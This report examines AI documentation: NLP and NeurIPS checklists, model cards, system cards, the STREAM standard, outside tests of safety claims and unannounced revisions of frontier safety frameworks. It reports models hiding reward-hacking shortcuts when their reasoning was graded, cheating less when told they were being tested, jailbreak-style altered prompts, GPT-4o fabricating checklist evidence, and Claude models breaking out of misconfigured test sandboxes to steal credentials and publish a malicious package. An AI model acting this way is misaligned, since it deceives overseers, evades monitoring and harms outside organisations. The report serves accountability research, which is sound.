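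Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 73,922 answers from the 3,214 forms published with EMNLP 2025 papers. The current form groups most of its questions under headings, and authors who say they used no human annotators, for example, should not answer yes to a question about how they paid annotators. On 281 of the 1,809 forms from the main track (15.5%), authors contradicted themselves in this way at least once. The contradictions may be innocent misreadings, but simple software could have caught all of them, and the papers had all passed peer review.

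Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why. In the main track, 45% of those explanations were empty or had ten words or fewer. Word count is a crude test, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge, since "We collected no personal data" may be all a reader needs. More worryingly, 53% of authors dismissed a mandatory question about the potential risks of their work. Some may have been right that there was nothing to discuss, but 17% of the justifications for answering "no" to this question were blank.

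Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check the yes answers, but they noticed that some authors who claimed to have discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details. So publication has made it possible to measure checklist accuracy in NLP, but nobody appears to have done it at scale.

### A language model checks the NeurIPS form

NeurIPS has kept its own checklist, which had 15 questions in 2024. Under the instructions reprinted in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), papers without it face rejection before review. The guidance gives authors mixed incentives. It states that reviewers will not penalise honesty about limitations, but also that, for papers with experiments, answering "no" on reproducibility "will not be perceived well by the reviewers".

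*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on GPT-4 that the conference let authors try in 2024. For each question, the model received the paper and the author's answer and justification. It then wrote a review and marked the answer as fine or as needing improvement. Authors volunteered 234 submissions, and reviewers never saw the results.

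Authors mostly liked it. Of the 63 who answered surveys both before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. Authors' most common complaints were inaccuracy and excessive strictness. Every submission received between 8 and 13 "needs improvement" marks out of 15, and more than half received at least 12, so the marks gave authors little information and can't help an editor find the bad papers.

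Authors put much of their effort into the justifications on the form rather than into the paper. Fourteen planned to write better justifications, while only six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing. Among the forty papers that came back for a second check, more than half of the rewritten justifications were over twice as long as before.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether an author could exploit this. They gave a second language model, GPT-4o, the authors' justifications and the assistant's feedback, and had it rewrite the justifications over three rounds without changing the papers. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were fabrications. One described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper, and another gave a made-up web address for a code repository. The assistant had access to the whole paper, but it accepted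 these statements as evidence for themselves and gave them full marks.

Newer models still have this weakness. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, Opritoiu (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash ten papers whose checklists falsely claimed a working link to the code. In eight cases the model took its evidence from the checklist. Telling it in capital letters to check for itself made its verdicts more critical, but it still used the authors' answers unless the checklist was deleted. In another Delft thesis, *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, Simeonova (2026) removed the authors' answers from 80 NeurIPS papers and had the same model fill in the checklist from scratch. It agreed with human annotators on 85% of answers.

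These are small student projects, but they suggest a simple improvement. A checker, human or machine, could answer the questions before looking at the author's answers. NeurIPS has moved on to studying whether language models help with reviewing in general, rather than with the checklist. Its 2026 experiment randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without one.

### What a model card is supposed to contain

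Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal for model cards had nine sections:

- model details, such as who built it and which version it is
- intended uses, and uses to avoid
- factors that might affect performance, such as a person's age or the camera that took a picture
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative results
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues asked for results on combinations of factors as well as single ones, because a model can work well for women and for older people but badly for older women. They asked for less information about training data, which companies often keep secret.

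The proposal was voluntary. Its most influential adopter was Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, where the card is a text file that accompanies the model. The site's template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave them out.

*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early study of what Hugging Face model cards contained. About 74% of the cards had a filled-in section on training, compared with 17% for limitations, 15% for evaluation and 2% for environmental impact. Developers mostly documented how to run or retrain a model and left out the information users need to decide whether to trust it.

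The same team added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads then tended to rise, though the association was only moderate. If the cards caused the rise, that gives developers a commercial reason to write them, but no particular reason to describe a model's faults.

### What the cards contain now

Almost all popular models now have a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498. About 75% included safety-specific content, but the analysis relied on keyword searches, so a card that merely warns that the model "may generate harmful content" could count. The number of downloads did not predict how much a card said about safety and governance, so popularity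 evidently doesn't force developers to disclose more.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found similar gaps when it closely compared ten cards with the requirements in 26 guidelines on AI ethics. All ten explained the quality of the data, training process or results, and six gave some assessment of the risks of using the model. None described security measures against outside threats, which the guidelines often require. Earlier studies had praised half of the ten cards, so typical cards are probably worse.

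In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to score documentation more systematically. They read 100 Hugging Face model cards and found 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information. They then built a scoring system that gives 45% of the marks to critical risks and safety evaluation. For each of 50 models, software searched the web for documentation, and three language models decided by majority vote whether each item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The whole process cost less than $3.

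xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The largest losses concerned deception by the model, followed by hallucinations (made-up facts) and child safety. Each of these was worth four points per model, so across 50 models the developers lost roughly 74%, 62% and 58% of the available points.

These scores warrant some caution. The sample included vision models, and a test for deception may make little sense for a program that labels photographs. A majority vote also doesn't remove a bias that all three judges share. Language models differed greatly in leniency when researchers used them to check CONSORT items.

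The choice of items matters even more, because a company can look open or secretive depending on the list. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Its 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, gave xAI 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score, in the same month that the Atlas placed the company near the top. The Atlas gives most weight to safety topics, while the index also covers topics such as how a company acquired its data and what happens after release.

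The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall probably comes from new indicators and newly covered companies, so it doesn't show that every company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, which shows that the standard is achievable. The 2024 edition relied on information from the developers themselves, as Mamirov and colleagues note, so it partly measured how willing companies were to cooperate.

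*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower audit of the test results that developers and others publish. The audit combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, testing software and community contributions. Rerunning a test requires knowing at least the model's temperature setting (how random its answers were) and maximum answer length. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric.

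Developers and outside evaluators had both reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and developers filled in none. The zero may slightly understate what developers disclosed, because a setting published only in a long PDF might not have reached the database. But a reader who consults the public record in the ordinary way would also have trouble finding that setting.

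All of these studies measure completeness. Under the Atlas's rules, a developer that described a fabricated jailbreak test in detail would earn full marks. Almost no research on model cards tests whether their contents are true, and tests of documented safety claims have mostly concerned system cards.

Reuel and colleagues come closest, because they can compare scores from different sources. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. A different prompt or a longer time limit can change a score a great deal, so these differences don't show that anyone lied. But when the settings are missing, a reader can't tell an honest difference in method from a flattering choice of settings or an invented number.

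### What a blank field should tell a reader

According to the unravelling argument in economics, readers should assume the worst when information is not disclosed. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

Suppose five developers have each tested their own model's resistance to misuse, and the models scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best. Each developer can publish its true score or leave the field blank, and wants readers to think as highly of its model as possible. Readers know that all five developers ran the test.

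| Developers still leaving the field blank | What a reader should expect behind a blank | Who now gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

If every developer stays silent, readers assume each has an average score, so the two best developers publish to set themselves apart. This lowers the average among those who remain, which makes the developer with a 3 look worse than it is. It publishes too, and then so does the developer with a 2. In the end only the worst developer stays silent, and readers can infer that its score is low. According to this argument, disclosure does not need to be compulsory.

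Real model cards are full of blanks, so some of the argument's assumptions must fail. One is that readers are suspicious enough of blanks. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Players generally revealed high numbers and hid low ones, as the theory predicts. But many guessers didn't draw the right conclusion from silence, and on average they guessed too high. Players with low numbers anticipated this fairly accurately and earned more by staying silent.

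Players became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the hidden number had been. Readers of model cards rarely find out what an empty field left out. They may also be less alert than the players, who knew there was a number to hide.

Another assumption is that the developer has the information and could publish it without harm. But a small team may never have tested its model for deception, and a large company may have run the test but fear that the details would help attackers or competitors. So a blank doesn't always mean a bad result, and how much it should worry a reader depends on how often developers publish their good and bad results. Suppose that half of all developers have a bad result on some test. If 90% of those with good results publish them and 10% of those with bad results do, then 90% of the blanks come from developers with bad results. But if only 20% of the good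 results and 5% of the bad ones are published, a blank raises the chance of a bad result from 50% to just 54%.

By this reasoning, readers could learn almost nothing about a particular model from the lack of an environmental impact section in its early Hugging Face card, because 98% of cards lacked one. A leading company's silence about deception would be more informative now. Both OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered tests of how their models behave when they might mislead or cheat, so a rival of similar size can't easily claim that nobody does such tests.

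Blanks on a form can be more informative if respondents have to give a reason for them. On the NeurIPS form, "N/A" can mean either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available, which leaves the reason ambiguous. Three separate answers would be much more useful: "we did not run this test", "we ran it but are withholding the result" and "this test does not apply to our model".

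The unravelling argument also holds only if what developers publish is true. If readers can't catch a false score, a developer with a 1 can publish a 5 instead of staying silent. Filling in every field is then no longer evidence of a good model, and a scoring system that rewards completeness will reward false entries, just as the NeurIPS assistant gave full marks to a code repository that did not exist.

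## System cards: which safety claims an outsider can test

Anyone can download and run most of the models on Hugging Face, but the models that system cards describe are usually available only through the developer's own service, with its safeguards switched on. Outsiders can test some of a system card's claims in an afternoon, while others concern things that only the developer's staff could have observed.

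### One card in detail

Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, 2026, is about 250 pages long. It begins with catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and the model working against its developer. Later chapters cover hacking, harmful requests, how safely the model operates software by itself, its apparent welfare and its general abilities. The longest chapter, at more than 70 pages, covers alignment, or whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends.

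Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. About two pages of the alignment chapter cover testing by two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

Anthropic concludes that the catastrophic risks from releasing Opus 4.8 remain low, but it also reports that the model was somewhat more vulnerable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a web page or file. Anthropic says its safeguards close the gap in practice. It also found signs that the model sometimes reasoned about how its answers would be graded.

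### What it would take to check each statement

The table sorts some of the card's statements by the evidence an outsider would need to test them. The sorting is approximate, since a determined outsider can often test a weaker version of a claim with less evidence.

| Statement about Opus 4.8 | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| It acknowledges opposing political views more often than Opus 4.7 | Public access to both models |
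| Its score on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad | Public access and the published problems |
| It fails to report flawed code much less often than earlier models | Public access to test the trend, Anthropic's test cases to check the figures |
| Its scores on tests related to biological weapons | The test questions and a version without safeguards |
| It is less capable than Claude Mythos Preview | Access to a model that was not on general release |
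| Anthropic's web crawler did not collect password-protected pages | Internal records |
| What monitoring of its use inside Anthropic found | Internal records |

An outsider could test the claim about politics by writing a hundred questions, putting them to both models and comparing the answers. This would show whether the claim is roughly right, though it would not reproduce Anthropic's figure.

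Public access is much less useful for testing claims about biological weapons, because a refusal doesn't show what information the model could provide. SecureBio, which tests what AI models can do in biology, needed special access to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For eight days in April 2026 it had two pre-release versions with the filter on biological content turned off. The model outscored all of SecureBio's human experts on its knowledge tests, while results on practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. An ordinary customer could not have repeated this assessment. When its results are suitable for publication, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so readers can compare the two.

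Outsiders can check a few statements by reading alone. Anthropic described a change to one of its weapons thresholds as a clarification. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new one covers only models that could replace the scarce, world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that Anthropic's policy calls the change a revision. The new threshold is not strictly harder, because the old wording required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 and the new wording includes damage on the same scale. But the changes to the required capability and the scale of damage are both substantive, so "clarification" is a poor description. Readers can judge this because Anthropic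 printed the two versions side by side.

### STREAM, a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests

Most readers will never get access to the questions in a biological weapons test. They can at least ask whether the developer described the test well enough for an expert to assess it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for this, citing CONSORT as an example of what reporting standards had done for another field. It applies to benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, that measure chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

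- **Threat relevance:** who might misuse the ability, what score would be worrying, and a sample question with its answer
- **Test construction:** how many questions there were, what form they took, and who or what graded the answers
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and how testers tried to get the best performance out of it
- **Performance:** typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
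- **Baseline:** how human experts scored, or why there is no such comparison
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what results would have changed its mind, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed

A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only a stated minimum. For the criterion that asks for a sample question, the minimum is one question with an answer, and the developer may black out dangerous details. To get the full point, the developer must also say whether the question is representative of the test.

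Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears in someone else's paper. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then publicly confirms having seen it. That would add a small amount of outside verification to a document the developer otherwise writes alone.

STREAM measures completeness. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. They try to prevent superficial compliance by asking concrete questions. For example, they ask whether a report gives the question-writers' expertise and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers, rather than just whether it describes how the test was developed.

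### What three reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who contributed to STREAM, then applied it to three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Some STREAM criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated ones, so the comparison counted 23 criteria.

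Taken together, the tests in the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully, but no single test came close to 16. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these gaps. No report gave an example question, fully described how testers elicited the model's best performance, or specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without that last detail, it is hard for readers to tell whether the developer would have treated any result as unfavorable.

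An omission can mislead even when every published number is right. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting in virology laboratories, using a format with one correct answer per question. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so OpenAI was hardly concealing anything. But a reader of its report would have got the wrong impression that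 o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so they could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, and a comparison using 2026 cards might be more favorable.

No developer appears to have announced that it follows STREAM, though the developers know about it. Staff at AI companies commented on drafts, and Reed and colleagues invited the three companies to dispute their scores. In June 2026 Reuel and colleagues complained that recent efforts to improve AI evaluation reporting in general "remain proposals on paper". Developers have less reason to comply than researchers reporting a drug trial, because they publish their own cards and no editor can send one back.

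### Testing the claims by prompting the model

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, went beyond checking completeness and tested whether published claims were true. They searched the Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 system cards for statements about mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias. Three researchers read 178 candidate statements and agreed that 56 were safety claims.

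Of the 56 claims, an outsider could test 29 by sending prompts to the model. Another 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that an outsider could not repeat, six concerned one component, such as a filter, in isolation, and three were claims that no prompt could clearly settle. Anthropic's claims were more often testable (20 of 31) than OpenAI's (9 of 25), but all of OpenAI's were about harmful and violent content, so the two shares are not directly comparable. The study left out claims about weapons, hacking and alignment. A smaller share of those would probably be testable, since they depend more on restricted tests and internal evidence.

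Moshood and colleagues then searched SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, for prompts that could test the 29 claims. They found at least one relevant prompt for only 17 of them. A benchmark can cover the same topic as a claim without testing the claim. For example, requests for self-harm instructions do not test how supportively a model talks to someone in distress.

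If a model answered a harmful request it should have refused, that would be evidence against 11 of the 29 claims. SORRY-Bench had relevant prompts for nine of the 11. The team selected 97 prompts, and both models refused more than 95% of them in their original wording. The team then used software to produce 1,836 altered versions and sent them to both models. A majority vote of three automated classifiers determined whether each model had refused or complied.

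The classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original prompt but seemed to comply with an altered one. Human reviewers confirmed 19 of them. According to Moshood and colleagues, these 19 failures contradicted six of the nine claims.

### Why the 293 other cases matter

At least 253 of the 312 apparent failures were false alarms. In 159 of them, the reviewers found that the altered prompt no longer asked for anything harmful, so the model was right to answer. In another 94, the model had not really complied. The reviewers were unsure or could not agree about another 40.

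An outsider who trusted the classifiers would have reported that, when prompts the models had refused were altered, the models failed on about 9% of the altered versions. The confirmed figure is about 0.6%. A developer could fairly have objected to the 9% figure, and readers might then have dismissed the 19 real failures too. Critics who accuse a developer of publishing a false claim need evidence at least as good as the evidence they ask of the developer.

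The classifiers' flags were informative. If the classifiers missed no real failures, they flagged all 19 of them and about 9% of the other responses, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 12. But only about one in 180 responses was a real failure, so a flagged response still had only a 6% chance of being one.

Checking the altered prompts in advance would not have solved the problem. In a sample of 150, 89% had kept their harmful intent, compared with only 28% of the flagged cases. Models tend to answer requests that have become harmless, so a search for answered requests turns up a disproportionate share of faulty prompts.

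The same problem can arise inside a system card. Anthropic's alignment chapter includes an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and readers of any such audit need to know how often people checked the automated grades. STREAM has a criterion for this. Classifiers can also miss real failures, but Moshood and colleagues reviewed only the flagged cases, so nobody knows how many the classifiers missed.

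### Did the researchers read the claims fairly?

In at least one case, Moshood and colleagues probably tested a broader claim than Anthropic had made. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 on a benchmark that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. It reported that the model sometimes declined to answer even when it had enough information, and wrote that this makes the model less informative but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues took the last few words as a general promise about the model, and counted the claim as contradicted when the model responded to one altered prompt with a list of ethnic slurs.

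In context, Anthropic's sentence described the effect of declining to answer on that benchmark. The list of slurs is a real failure, and it recurred in all four repeat runs, but it doesn't show that the sentence was false.

The other contradictions also rest on less evidence than "six of nine" suggests. Combining the study's results by topic gives the following picture.

| Model and topic | Confirmed failures | Refusal claims tested | Claims contradicted |
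|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, mental health and self-harm | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8, harmful and violent content | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8, fairness and bias | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, harmful and violent content | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, fairness and bias | 4 | 0 | – |

Five of the six contradicted claims depend on two responses. All four contradictions on mental health come from one response. Opus 4.8 was tested on 474 altered versions of mental health prompts it had refused. One failure in 474 disproves a claim that the model always refuses, but not a claim that it nearly always does. At least ten of the 19 failures contradicted no claim, either because they were irrelevant to the claims tested or because the card made no claim on the topic. A developer can therefore do well on this kind of test by making few claims.

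Moshood and colleagues excluded some claims that a single failure could not refute, such as a statement that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". But the three researchers agreed least on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The team tested both models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company usually adds when it builds a product. According to the Opus 4.8 card, the model's mental health responses had got worse in some respects, mainly without a system prompt, and Anthropic had strengthened the one on its own website to compensate. The study is therefore a fair test of the model as software companies receive it, but weaker evidence about what people see on Anthropic's website.

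The study still matters because it is a rare attempt to check published safety claims against a model's behaviour, and it found failures that the unaltered benchmark missed. Developers could make such checks easier by stating each claim as a rate under specified conditions.

Prompting may also become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). These results are tentative, and peralice chose a line that had seemed especially revealing in earlier tests. If the results hold up, good behaviour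 in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use, whether an outsider or the developer runs the test.

### Damaging facts that only the developer could find

The best argument for letting developers write their own system cards is that they sometimes volunteer bad news that no outsider could have discovered. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a good example involving shortcuts, also called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For instance, a model asked to write a program might write one that only prints the answers the grader expects.

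Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In one of Google's training runs, the model's score depended partly on this reasoning, so it could score higher by not mentioning a shortcut it had taken.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of Google's report. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the drop. Anyone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half,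 when it had probably increased.

Outsiders could not have found this by prompting a released model. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the evidence existed only in Google's training records. For the same reason, the result does not show that Gemini 4 Argon itself learned to hide its shortcuts.

The admission is credible for the same reason as a biologist's statement that an experiment was not blinded, because few people would make it if it were false. But it did Google fairly little harm, since the run was not part of any model that customers used and the result is a useful warning to other developers. Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than its predecessor probably hurt the company more, because businesses were deciding whether to buy that model.

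Readers also cannot tell from an admission how much a developer left out. A company that found ten problems and published three would look as candid as one that found three and published them all.

### Honest mistakes

A developer can also publish a false statement that it believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the only questions the company had used in training from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, were the public training questions. Anthropic had actually mixed the public training and test questions and trained on part of the mixture. It corrected the card the same month. The error probably did little harm, because the reported scores came from separate questions that Anthropic had not used in training, but only somebody with access to the training records could have spotted it.

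A more serious mistake came to light in July 2026. In some tests that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the test machines were misconfigured and connected to the open internet, and that three Claude models used the connection to get into the real systems of three organisations. One model took login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious package in the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before it was removed.

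The earliest incidents were in April, but Anthropic didn't discover them until late July. It searched its old transcripts because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its disclosure that its standard safeguards, which had been reduced or removed for the tests, would have blocked what the models did.

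If Anthropic had described these tests as offline in a system card, the description would have been complete and sincere but false. Neither an expert checking the card against STREAM nor anyone prompting the released model would have found the error.

Brinsa does not connect the affected tests to any published card. A connection to the Opus 4.8 card is possible, since the incidents began in April and that card, which has a chapter on hacking, came out in late May. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review of the incidents in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access to all the transcripts.

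## Frontier safety frameworks: unannounced changes and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A frontier safety framework sets out what a developer promises to do, and a system card describes what the developer did with one model. If the framework came first, outsiders can compare the two, much as readers compare a trial paper with its registration.

Suppose a developer promises in January not to release any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks until an outside firm has tested its safeguards. In June it releases a model whose system card reports a score of 62% and no outside testing. Even without the test logs, anyone can see that the developer seems to have broken its promise. The score could still be wrong, but few developers would invent a score that incriminates them.

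This only works if readers know what the developer promised and can tell whether it kept the promise. If the developer had raised the limit to 70% in May without telling anyone, a reader who had only the latest framework would find nothing wrong. And if it had promised only "appropriate testing" for "highly capable" models, it could argue that 62% didn't count as highly capable or that its own tests were appropriate.

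Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks, since tests go out of date and one framework covers every model a company builds. But no public registry keeps the old versions. Each company hosts its own framework and decides how to describe changes to it.

### How Zhu measured unannounced changes

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, checked how well those descriptions match the changes. Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Zhu had to get fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not find three known versions. Nine times, a developer had replaced a file without changing its web address or version label, so two readers could have different documents with the same label. Two of those replacements made material changes.

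Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions of their safety frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of their revisions, looking for each old commitment in the new version and for new commitments that had no predecessor. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result. For example, changing "will" to "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without making it more or less binding isn't.

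Zhu then read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement post, and sorted each material change into one of three groups:

- **Announced:** somebody who read only the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or the group of commitments it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change.
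- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change even in general terms.

If M is the number of material changes, P the number partly announced and S the number that are silent, the silent revision rate has two versions:

Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI made 42 material changes between the trial ("Beta") version of its Preparedness Framework and version 2. It announced 14 of them only partly and 10 not at all. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 57% (24/42) on a strict count, which includes the partly announced changes, and 24% (10/42) on a lenient count, which excludes them.

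| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
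| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu left them out of the rate, although they contained 88 material changes that readers could find only by comparing the texts. Counting these changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

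The lenient rate is the fairer measure of what developers failed to mention, while the strict rate better shows whether a reader can rely on the changelog alone. For example, a line such as "we made safeguard requirements less prescriptive" might give a reader the general idea, but it won't show whether a particular test is still compulsory.

Some of the unannounced changes look important. OpenAI added a footnote under which a model fine-tuned or otherwise derived from one below its "High" risk threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures. It also replaced its commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause on third-party evaluation that OpenAI can apply at its discretion. OpenAI's twelve-item changelog mentions neither change.

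Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about its move to version 3.0 and explained at length why it was dropping its commitment to pause development unilaterally. But it never mentioned removing a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Writing more doesn't seem to do much to prevent such omissions. The strict rate was lower where developers listed more separate items, but with only eight revisions, that pattern could easily be chance.

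The best remedy Zhu found is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest, from 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu assigned these five revisions a rate of zero and traced one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1, as a check. The redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written accounts left two of them unannounced on the strict reading. Readers can find every edit in a redline, but they still have to work out which ones matter.

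### Did the frameworks get weaker?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a companion or non-binding text. This doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall, because the figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of those counted as strengthening, the share would fall to 48%. Counting them all that way would be too generous because new commitments can be trivial, though weakenings can be trivial too. Zhu also counted any change that went both ways as a weakening. Excluding these mixed changes gives 70%.

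Developers were less likely to make it clear when they had weakened a commitment than when they had strengthened one, though they mentioned the affected topics about equally often. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) were unannounced. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%.

I would expect changelogs written by a company's staff to look like this even if nobody meant to mislead, because people like to describe what they have built. Zhu also draws no conclusion about intent. The statistical evidence for the gap is weaker than it first appears, because Zhu's test treats the changes as independent when many come from the same revision and changelog. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time. OpenAI's figure also compares 30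 weakenings with only two strengthenings.

### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model first sorted all 710 commitments, and Zhu then settled the doubtful cases individually. To test reliability, Zhu had the same model repeat the work three times, re-examined every commitment on which any run disagreed with the existing codes, and had fresh copies of the model recode those cases blind. These checks led Zhu to change 125 codes for whether a change was announced. Of these, 84 went from silent to partly announced, which lowers the lenient rate but does not affect the strict rate.

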